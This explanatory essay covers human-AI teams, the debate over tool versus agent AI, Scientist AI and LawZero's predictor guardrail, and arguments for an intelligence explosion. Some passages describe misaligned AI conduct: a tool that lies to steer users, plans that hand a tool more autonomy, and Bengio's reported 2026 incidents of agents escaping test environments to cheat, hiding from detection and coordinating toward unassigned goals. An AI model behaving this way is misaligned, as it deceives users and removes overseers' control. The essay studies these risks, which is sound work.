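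A newer result is more favourable to teams. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

A simple calculation shows why this helps. If three judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but only 70% if they always make the same mistakes. Adding a doctor to a group of similar models can therefore help even if the doctor is less accurate than they are. Pooling separate answers also means that no one person has to decide when to overrule the machine, as people did in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. The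 cases were written descriptions, though, so the result may not fully apply in a busy hospital.

Chess suggests that such an advantage may not last. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that let people team up with engines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They were good at judging which engine to trust in each position. Engines have since become so strong that a person rarely has anything to add. In the world correspondence championship, where players may use engines, almost every game is now a draw.

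In other fields people still have something to contribute. Researchers remain better than models at judging which safety proposals are promising, so if the pattern in the older experiments holds, they should gain from working with AI on that task. With a mathematical proof in Lean, users don't have to guess whether to trust the AI, because the proof checker lets them verify its work, much as a forklift driver can see the load.

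### When the user adds almost nothing

An amplifier needs an input. In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) proposes a rough measure of that input, the number of choices a person makes. A writer makes about one choice per word, so a 10,000-word story contains about 10,000 choices. Someone who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100, and the program has to fill in the rest. Chiang thinks it does this by averaging what other writers have done or by imitating one of them, and that neither produces interesting art.

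Ashby would have accepted a hundredfold gain, since he saw nothing wrong with a 1-bit choice leading to a much larger one. People can also contribute by selecting instead of describing. Chiang mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who used an image generator to make more than 100,000 pictures and exhibited 20. He kept about one in 5,000, which adds about 12 bits of selection for each exhibited picture to the detailed instructions he wrote. Chiang is willing to call someone who works like this an artist.

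Many users contribute far less. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Import AI, January 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes setting his agents to work and falling asleep in the back of a car. He chose the task and, after waking, read their analysis on his phone, but the agents did the work in between without him.

One can test how much of a result comes from the user by replacing the user. If Miller's neighbour had used the same program, the exhibition would have looked quite different, but Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP would probably have been just as good if a student had asked for it. Chen and colleagues came close to running this test with their AI agents, which did no better when an experienced researcher supplied the starting idea. The people who designed the scoring still mattered a great deal, because a different score would have led the agents to search for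 something else.

In such cases the machine gives people more power to get what they want, but it doesn't amplify their intelligence. It is more like the bulldozer than the electric bicycle. A clever user and an ordinary one get much the same proof, just as a strong driver and a weak one move the same amount of earth. But users can still differ greatly in what they ask for.

People may soon lose even the choice of task. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, recalls that mathematicians had been saying AI could carry out work but not decide its direction. Seven weeks later, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award. One person's change of job is weak evidence about what AI can do, but it suggests that at least one leading mathematician expected the work to move there. If an AI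 also chose the problems and nobody read the results, it would have no user to amplify.

The answer also depends on whom we count as the user. Barak points out that NASA needed human computers, people who did calculations for a living, until the 1960s. Electronic computers extended what engineers could do and eventually ended the human computers' jobs. Licklider had already written that any machine is meant to help somebody, but that person may be outside the system, while the people inside it are there to help the machine.

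### A forklift in the weight room

Chiang uses the forklift to make a different point, comparing a student who has ChatGPT write an essay to someone who brings a forklift into the weight room. The forklift lifts the weights, but the person gets no stronger. Teachers set essays so that students will practise thinking, not because the world needs more student essays.

Barak and Chiang can both be right, because Barak is asking what a person can do with the machine and Chiang is asking what the person can do without it. An afternoon with a chatbot could improve what someone does with its help while leaving their unaided ability unchanged. In The Irish Times (2025), the writer Mark O'Connell describes the benefit that students may lose. He says that because he wrote essays about Edgar Allan Poe at university, "Poe has stayed read".

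Chiang offers no measurements, and the comparison leaves out some ways of using AI. A student who asks a model to find the weak points in a finished draft is using it more like a personal trainer than a forklift. Motive also matters, because a warehouse worker just wants the pallet on the shelf, while mathematicians often enjoy the effort itself. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), Barak writes that his favourite activity was to sit with a blank sheet of paper and think, and that AI is profoundly changing this process.

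Losing strength does little harm to forklift drivers, since they don't need muscles to see whether the load has been lifted. With intellectual work, people often need the same skill to check a result as to produce it. Someone who has never struggled to write a clear argument will find it harder to notice a bad one. At a symposium covered in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that people might be able to outsource thinking within a few years, but "you have to do the understanding for yourself". A mathematician can have Lean check a proof, but she still has to understand the subject to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

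## What separates a tool from an agent, and can a very capable system remain a tool?

Holden Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He made the comparison in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and a forum user reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky thought the institute had simply assumed that such AI would act on its own.

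Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action A would do best on some measure P, given the available data D. A tool then shows the user a summary that includes A's likely results and other actions that scored well. An agent carries out A. He believed that programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it competed on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could instead have had it list its best guesses with a score for each.

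In his view, even a human-level tool would be much safer than an agent, because it would have no reason to mislead anyone. He also thought people could put such a tool through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and end up with a better tool. If it lacked data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once their reviews had shown that this worked as intended.

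### Is there any difference inside the machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that tools and agents would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both would need to understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, and find a good plan without checking every possible one. A tool would also have to explain its plan. He called these parts of Karnofsky's design "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work.

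The explanation may be the hardest part. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm the claim by reading the sequence. Developers could train the machine to give explanations that users accept, but then it might do best by manipulating them. The difference lies in what the program scores:

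plain tool: choose the action A with the highest P(A), then display A

persuader: choose the message m with the highest P(what the user does after reading m)

Suppose two navigation programs can display routes but can't drive the car. The fastest route takes 20 minutes, but half of all drivers distrust it and take their usual road, which takes 40, so displaying it leads to an average journey of 30 minutes. Another route takes 25 minutes, and everyone will follow it if the program falsely describes it as the fastest. A plain tool displays the 20-minute route, while a persuader displays the 25-minute route and lies about it because that gives the shorter average journey.

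A commenter on the researcher Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* (2014) suspected that "tool" and "agent" really describe the person using the system. This is partly right, since an engineer can put a route planner into a self-driving car without changing the planner. But a system that chooses its output for its effect on the reader differs from a plain tool, whoever uses it. Karnofsky's argument for safety depends more on that difference than on whether the last instruction is "display" or "execute".

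Yudkowsky also doubted that developers would naturally build tools. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People overestimate how often software requires their approval because they mostly notice the cases where it does. Developers include a person when human advice is worth the time and money it takes, which it often isn't.

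### Four scales instead of two categories

Dividing machines into just tools and agents also groups very different machines together. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces this division with four scales that run from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. One scale for measuring it is adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 3, a system does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.

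Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A system that can only observe its surroundings always scores 0. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the world only through people, and 3 if it can affect physical objects directly. A system with comprehensive powers scores 3, 4 and 5 in those same three cases.

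At the lowest level of goal complexity, a system has no goal. At higher levels, it pursues one goal through a long series of steps, then balances many subgoals, then generates new goals. Generality ranges from a single task to everything people can do with their minds.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, answering in text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
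| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo has as much autonomy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but it can affect only a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than a Waymo car but much less able to hurt anyone directly. A system's mix of autonomy, generality and ability to affect the world also changes when developers give the same model a browser, a memory or more time to reason, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing an agent for each use.

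The scores are judgements, and the step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. The efficacy scale may also understate what a system can do through people. Google Maps does not control any cars, but so many drivers follow its directions that it can change the traffic it predicts.

Still, the scales give Karnofsky's proposal a more precise meaning. The tool he had in mind would score high on generality and could work out plans for complex goals, but would have little autonomy and would affect the world only through people. Whether a very capable system can remain a tool depends on whether developers can keep raising generality and goal complexity without raising autonomy and efficacy.

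### Plans that use the planner

Armstrong argues in his post that a tool's plans would tend to give it more autonomy. Suppose a hospital asks a tool for the best way to shorten waiting times within its budget. The best plan makes good use of everything the hospital has, including the tool. If the tool can revise appointments every minute, a plan that puts it in charge of them will probably work better than any plan that leaves them to the staff. The tool therefore recommends turning itself into an agent. Armstrong expects the best plan for almost any goal to give the tool control in this way, and increasingly so as the tool becomes more capable.

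The plan doesn't have to mention agents. It could involve copying the software into another system, or getting the staff to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations. In the second case, the tool would still be rated on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales as affecting the world only through people, though those people would no longer decide much.

In an earlier post, *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong considered what happens when people read the plan first. A plan that they would abandon halfway can't achieve its goal, so it scores badly. The plans that score well are ones people won't stop, either because the plans are good or because people discover what is wrong with them too late. People also have to judge a complicated plan from a summary, which could leave out whatever they would most object to. Armstrong concluded that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem,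 and that spot checks would help only a little.

One commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post objected that a tool asked to do a limited job and stop will stop. Armstrong answered that it can suggest a plan for creating an agent before it stops. The commenter also pointed out that Google Maps, when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't send anyone to Timbuktu. This objection is better, but it works because Google Maps searches only for routes. Putting Google Maps in charge of the traffic lights might shorten the journey, but the program never evaluates that option because it isn't a route. A planner that can search over any action doesn't have this limit. Armstrong conceded that he had shown his result only for a toy example and that the real question was how widely it applied.

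Language models can consider almost any action, so his argument applies to them, though in a less sinister way than he feared. If someone asks a model how to check a website for changes every hour, it will probably write a small program that does the checking. The advice is good and involves no trick, but the user creates a simple agent by running the program. In this version of the argument, people give up control one decision at a time because each plan is better than doing the work themselves, and this can happen even if the tool has no goals.

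### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, gives two further reasons to expect agents to win in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. The first is economic. Gwern writes that people want to be at their destination without having driven, not to have excellent directions to it. A tool's advice leaves the customer with work that an agent would do for them.

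That work takes up a larger share of the total time as machines improve. Suppose a job takes nine hours, and a colleague then spends an hour reviewing it. Skipping the review would shorten the whole job by only 10%. Now suppose an AI system does the nine hours of work in nine minutes. The whole job takes 69 minutes, and the review accounts for 87% of them. Skipping the review would now make the job nearly eight times as fast. If the review stayed, even an infinitely fast machine would save only another nine minutes. Licklider's record of his working hours illustrated the same arithmetic, but here the person is the slow part.

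In financial trading, the delay from waiting for human approval can decide who makes the profit. If approval takes up half of a trading system's reaction time, speeding up the program can at most double the system's speed. Gwern thinks this explains why firms leave people out of trading decisions and why they can't always intervene in time when something goes wrong. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

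Gwern adds that keeping people in the process may not even make it safer. Drivers who follow a navigation system lose their sense of direction and become worse at noticing its mistakes. In chess tournaments that allowed engines, players eventually lost games because they clicked on the wrong square.

However, speed is not the only consideration. A review is worth paying for when

(chance that it catches a serious error) × (cost of that error) > cost of the review

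If a review costs $50 and catches one serious error in every thousand jobs, it pays for itself when such an error costs more than $50,000. If the machine improves until there is only one such error in ten thousand jobs, the error must cost more than $500,000. Better machines therefore weaken the case for review when mistakes are cheap, but a company may sensibly keep a person in charge of a chemical plant for a long time, because an accident there can be very expensive. The calculation assumes that the company paying for the review would also pay for the error. If the damage falls on others, companies will drop reviews that are worth keeping.

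Human review also adds little delay when the rest of the work is slow. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer immediately, with biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If an experiment takes three weeks, an hour of human review adds about 0.2% to the time. Zitnik envisages AI continuously comparing hypotheses with new results while scientists choose the experiments. By Amdahl's law, the arithmetic in Gwern's argument, a laboratory like this would save almost no time by removing the scientists.

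### Does choosing make a system more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, even at answering questions. The argument begins with what Gwern calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do everything a tool can, and it can also take other actions when they help. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool.

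The proof is valid if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful, as Gwern acknowledges. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool and doesn't show that developers will find either one. It also covers only performance, not risk. An agent with access to a company's bank account can do everything a financial adviser can, but it can also empty the account.

The rest of the argument is that choosing improves learning and reasoning. A system can choose how to use its computing power. Suppose it has 1,000 seconds for 100 questions, of which 90 need two seconds each and 10 need 80 seconds each. If it gives every question ten seconds, it answers only the 90 easy ones. If it decides how long to spend on each, it can answer all of them in 980 seconds. It can also choose which parts of a question to concentrate on. Language models do this with attention, a method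 that gives some words in a text more weight than others.

A system can also choose its own training examples. It may then need fewer of them, because it can skip those that add nothing new and pick those that correct its frequent errors. Gwern extends this to choosing the network's design and how much to adjust it after each example. The search program that designed image-recognition networks at Google made choices of this kind.

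Choosing experiments can save even more. Suppose an engineer knows that a plastic part begins to melt at one of 1,000 temperature settings. Testing the settings from the lowest up will take about 500 tests on average. If the engineer starts in the middle and uses each result to decide which half to search next, ten tests are enough. Gwern cites a less extreme case from statistics, in which designs that focus on the measurements that most need attention can be at least 50% more efficient than designs that treat all measurements equally.

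These are real advantages, but most of them don't require the system to act without permission. A tool could recommend each of the ten temperature tests and wait for the engineer to run it. The advantage comes from using earlier results to choose the next test, regardless of who runs it. A person can't approve every training example or every choice about which words matter, since there may be billions of them, but those choices take place inside the developer's computers. ChatGPT-3.5, for example, used attention in every answer but could only reply.

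Gwern would reply that no firm boundary separates a program from its surroundings, and that a program can do more the further its control extends. That is true of an AI system doing research that needs thousands of experiments, each depending on the one before. The system would learn much more slowly if a person had to approve every experiment. But this turns the argument about intelligence back into the economic argument, because the system is held back by slow approval.

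Another of Gwern's examples suggests that a little choice may be almost as useful as a lot. When customers join one of many queues at random, some queues become very long. If each customer compares two random queues and joins the shorter one, the longest queue becomes much shorter, but comparing three or more adds relatively little. Nobody has shown that AI research works like this. If it does, a tool that can make a few kinds of choice might gain most of the benefit of being an agent.

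### Many limited services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which people get the benefits of superintelligence without building a superintelligent agent. He called this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources, then delivers the result. Together the services could cover every task that people want done, including developing new services.

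A town that wanted a bridge might use one AI service to survey the river, several to propose designs, another to look for weaknesses in them, and another to estimate costs. The town council would then choose a design. Together, the services could plan a bridge as well as any general agent, though none of them would have a goal beyond its own task. People could test each service separately and examine what it passed to the next.

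Passing work between services takes time, so Gwern's economic argument applies here too. The town could save weeks by letting a program choose the design, hire the builders and pay them. Together, that program and the services it used would form an agent with considerable autonomy, even if no part was an agent by itself. A fixed budget and a deadline would still limit it, and Drexler's proposal relies on limits like these. These limits are easier to enforce for one bridge than for an open-ended task such as running a company.

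Drexler's services could share a single model. Developers now train one general network and use it for many kinds of work, but they can start it afresh for each task and give it only the information that task requires. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed an extreme version for mathematics. The machine would receive axioms and a statement, return a proof or disproof, and then reset to its original state. It would know nothing about people, so it couldn't manipulate them.

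Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP shows how valuable such a machine could be. A user could have received the proof as a file and checked it in Lean without giving the model any power to act. But Claude differs from the machine the commenter imagined, because it learned mathematics from a vast amount of human writing, which also taught it a great deal about people.

### An AI that only predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act (affordances) to be dangerous. They propose training a Scientist AI that would be very intelligent but have no goals, and whose only action would be to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

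One part of the system would propose theories to explain the data. Another would use them to answer questions, by averaging what the theories predict:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true)

A theory gets more weight if it is short and fits the data well. Each extra bit in its description halves its weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one takes 10 bits to describe and the other takes 12. Their weights are 80% and 20%. If the shorter theory gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm and the longer one gives it a 50% chance, the system's estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, compared with 1% if it relied only on the shorter theory.

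Scientist AI would also treat human writing differently from current language models, which learn to continue a text as its author might have and so can pick up the author's aims and mistakes. Scientist AI would record that a certain person made a claim and estimate separately whether the claim is true, so it could predict how a liar would behave without having learned to lie.

Bengio and colleagues answer Gwern's point about experiments by having the system estimate how much each proposed experiment would reveal. People or a simple program can then choose from the list. If two theories are equally likely, for example, an experiment would settle which is right if they predict opposite results, but would teach us nothing if they predict the same one. This approach would give scientists much of the benefit of adaptive experiments without an agent that learns by pursuing rewards.

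A system that only predicts could still influence events. Suppose a government asks whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Publishing a forecast of panic may cause one, while publishing a forecast of calm may prevent it. Either forecast could prove accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which removes the system's influence over the result. But the forecast then describes a slightly different situation from the one in which people read it.

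They also recognise that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, and reports the result in the next question. In Barak's analogy, the forklift would then have an AI driver. To prevent this, a second copy of Scientist AI would estimate the risk of each question and answer, and block any that were too dangerous.

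### What LawZero has published and built

Bengio founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero reports that Canada and Germany have jointly committed up to $300 million.

Its main publication so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a mathematical argument that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument requires that training never reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions. For example, developers may correct the system if it forecasts rain and the day stays dry, but they may not reward it because the forecast increased umbrella sales. The system then has no direct incentive to learn to influence people.

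A predictor could still become dangerous by accident. The proof deals with harms that require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. For example, if a disaster required 20 particular mistakes, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in a hundred billion billion. But the mistakes would not be independent if one underlying bias caused them all, so the proof also assumes that training doesn't favour the rare predictors that make such mistakes together.

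The design includes a guardrail that compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures each risk as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of harm. If p is 1% when the system withholds the answer and 2% when it answers, then answering raises the log-odds by about 0.7. A system that allows an increase of at most 0.5 would withhold the answer.

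LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its proof as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that include the predictor. The paper also specifies what the method for separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. This is a large gap because the predictor's honesty depends on that separation.

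By late 2026 LawZero had published a design, a proof and proposed experiments, but had not yet demonstrated a working product. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to do so in 2027. The predictor's first use would be to watch agents such as Claude and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software update and the predictor forecasts what could go wrong. LawZero is also working on ways to build agents on top of the predictor, in which the actions would be chosen by ordinary program code that people can inspect.

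According to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, a Scientist AI used as a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it watches, or the agent may find a way around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with companies that have far more money. In the short term, it plans to adapt an existing leading model, which is cheaper but provides weaker assurances because that model has already learned to imitate people and seek approval.

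### The record by late 2026

In 2022 and 2023, Karnofsky's prediction looked better than many had expected. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, write programs and give advice, but it only answered when somebody asked. Evidently a system could become quite general without much autonomy. Developers then connected similar models to browsers, files and other programs, and trained the models to use them.

Agents now do much of the work in software and AI research. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra partly for its ability to install and test programs, and Chen and colleagues' agents carried out two days of research at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that the software company Salesforce aimed to have a billion agents in use by the end of 2025. This was only a target, but it shows what the company thought its customers wanted. Gwern correctly predicted that demand for agents would be strong and that people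 would hand over more of the work as the systems improved.

The evidence that agents are more intelligent than tools is mixed. Reinforcement learning made models much more capable, as comparing GPT-4o with o3 shows. However, Bengio distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning in his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In reasoning training, the model learns to write out its thoughts before solving problems whose answers a computer can check. In agentic training, it learns to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters, or AI systems trained to predict their judgements, would score highly. Reasoning training supports Gwern's claim that systems do better when they control their own computation, but a model can receive all of that training and still only answer questions.

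Nobody has compared a leading agent with a system trained only to predict that had the same computing power and an equally good team. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the success of agents whether tools are inherently weaker or whether companies have mostly invested in what sells. LawZero may eventually provide something like the comparison needed to settle the matter. There is some evidence from biology that the outcome depends on the type of work. Zitnik reports that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that examples of AI repeatedly revising its hypotheses after new experiments are still often anecdotal.

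Millions of people still use models as tools that answer questions, and use the same models as agents that act, depending on the task. A person who wants to understand a medical diagnosis, for example, has little use for an agent. Tool use is quite stable when people choose it to suit the task, but a rule that everybody must use a tool even when an agent would be quicker is unstable, because anyone who breaks it gains an advantage.

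Agents have also had some of the failures that Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped from closed test environments to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. He attributes this partly to training agents to imitate people, who pursue their own goals, and partly to rewarding them for whatever achieves a result. An equally capable tool might not have been safe either, but the incidents show that an agent's price doesn't cover all the damage it can cause. Companies might choose differently if they had to pay for that damage.

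Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and he thought the right response would be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. Those measures would also have to cover capable tools, because a very short program can turn a tool into an agent. A company that runs a tool on its own computers can watch for users who try this and cut them off. Once it publishes the trained network, anyone with enough computing power can run it without this monitoring.

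## How does the argument from better tools to a singularity run, and where can it fail?

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, believed that machines would one day take over the design of machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences to argue that this would leave human intelligence far behind. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

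1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The usual fix is to add the premise that people designed the first machine. If that machine can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself.

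The repair works if one person designed the machine, but AI is built by teams. Suppose a thousand engineers spend five years building a machine that does the work of a hundred of them. It far surpasses any one person, yet it would need 50 years to repeat the team's work. Ten copies could do it in five, if the work can be divided among them and somebody can pay for them. So whether Good's intelligence explosion starts depends partly on what the machine costs.

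The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people could already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, though he gave no calculation to support this.

### Chalmers's version

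The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that critics could see which step they were rejecting. He distinguished human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, which is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
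3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step is conditional on nothing stopping people or machines from using their abilities. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

Step 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. This premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, because developers have made language models much more capable by extending the same basic method.

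Step 3 depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent maker can design proportionally more intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, as in Walsh's example of a system that never reaches level 2, intelligence soon levels off. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity.

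Chalmers also gave a version for people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It replaces intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. If people can write programs that program better than they do, and each gain in that ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to write such programs, then programming ability will explode. The importance of this explosion depends on which other abilities improve with it. A machine could become an excellent programmer and still be very bad at making peace, so Chalmers adds the premise that programming ability correlates with other abilities that matter, or at least with the ability to build systems that have them.

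### An argument about tools alone

Chalmers mentions that, in principle, the process could begin well below the human level. It is a short step from there to an argument that doesn't mention machine intelligence at all:

1. People can use their present tools to make better tools.
2. With better tools they can make still better ones, and each round brings at least as large a proportional gain as the last and takes less time.
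3. Nothing stops people from continuing.
4. So tools will soon become far more capable than today's.

The conclusion is about what people can do with their tools, so it differs from the singularity thesis. But if those tools include AI models, step 4 would give people access to problem-solving ability far beyond their own.

| Version | Starting point | Step that only this version needs |
|---|---|---|
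| Good | A machine that surpasses everyone | One machine has every intellectual ability at once |
| Chalmers | Human-level AI | People can extend the method that produced it |
| Tools only | People with today's tools | The people using the tools never hold up the process |

All three versions also need gains that don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next.

### The objection from history

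People have been using tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from a book about intelligence, argues that machines improving machines would therefore be less of a revolution than it sounds. Vinding quotes a 2010 essay in which the software engineer Ramez Naam uses the chip maker Intel as an example. Intel's engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips. Faster chips allow more detailed simulations, and the design software takes over more of the engineers' work. Naam calls Intel a superhuman intelligence that improves itself, since no individual could do what its people and computers do together. Yet Intel had not pulled far ahead of everyone else. Its growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's.

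Boaz Barak gave a more optimistic account of the same process in a 2017 blog post. He wrote that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use it to make further progress. Quantum physics helps engineers build computers, for example, and computers help physicists run simulations. He expected the acceleration to continue, but saw no need to think of the machines as a new species.

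The figures for chips fit Naam's view better. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years. If better chips had made chip design ever faster, the later doublings should have come closer together. But Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers needed about 18 times as much research to keep up the old pace.

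Defenders of the singularity thesis reply that people were a fixed part of this loop. Intel's computers became enormously faster, but its engineers still thought at the same speed, slept at night and took more than twenty years to educate. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that people made every gain from farming, science and computers while unable to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they learn. An AI system could use its gains to do all three. Steady growth in the past is therefore weak evidence about what would happen once the loop no longer needed people. This answers the objection well but gives no positive reason to expect an explosion.

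Yudkowsky uses the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942 to explain the issue. Each neutron that split an atom led on average to k new ones. With k at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of the split atoms. Without those late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

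For AI, k is the return on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence, and the feedback threshold is the point where k reaches 1. Yudkowsky expects the process to fizzle out if k is below 1, and expects growth like the world economy's, but faster, if k is slightly above 1. An explosion requires k to be well above 1 on the quick steps alone, such as an AI system rewriting its own code instead of waiting for a new chip factory.

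The reactor example is useful because it separates how much each round adds from how long the round takes. Yudkowsky doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. Intel's engineers and factories were like the reactor's delayed neutrons, in that they kept the process going but also kept it slow.

### When the user is the slow part

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up when people automate a share p of the time a job takes and the automated part becomes s times as fast:

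speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the automated part takes no time at all, this reduces to the formula behind Licklider's record of his working hours.

| Share of research time automated | Speed-up if that part takes no time | Speed-up if that part runs 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 |
| 100% | No limit | 20 |

Automating the last few per cent of research matters most when the machines are already very fast. Going from 90% to 99% automation makes research another ten times faster if the machines are instant, but only about two and a half times faster if they are 20 times as fast as people.

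A fixed human share also changes the shape of the growth. In Solomonoff's model, the doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, with no lower limit. If 10% of the first two years is human work that never gets faster, the doublings take 2 years, 1.1, 0.65, 0.425 and so on, but never less than 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The growth then has no mathematical singularity and is limited to five doublings a year, or a factor of 32, compared with one doubling every two years at the start.

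This is why the reply to the objection from history depends on the difference between a tool and an agent. Research done with tools always includes some human time, because the user has to decide what to do next, while an agent can reduce that time to zero. Better tools alone could therefore speed up research a lot, but for the rounds to keep getting shorter, the tools would eventually have to work without their users.

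The line between tools and agents is less sharp in practice. Users can hand over larger tasks as their tools improve, and one person can direct many projects at once. But somebody who makes one decision a year and approves whatever comes back is hardly using a tool any more. Gwern's argument that people slow down fast machines suggests that competition would push laboratories toward this level of human involvement.

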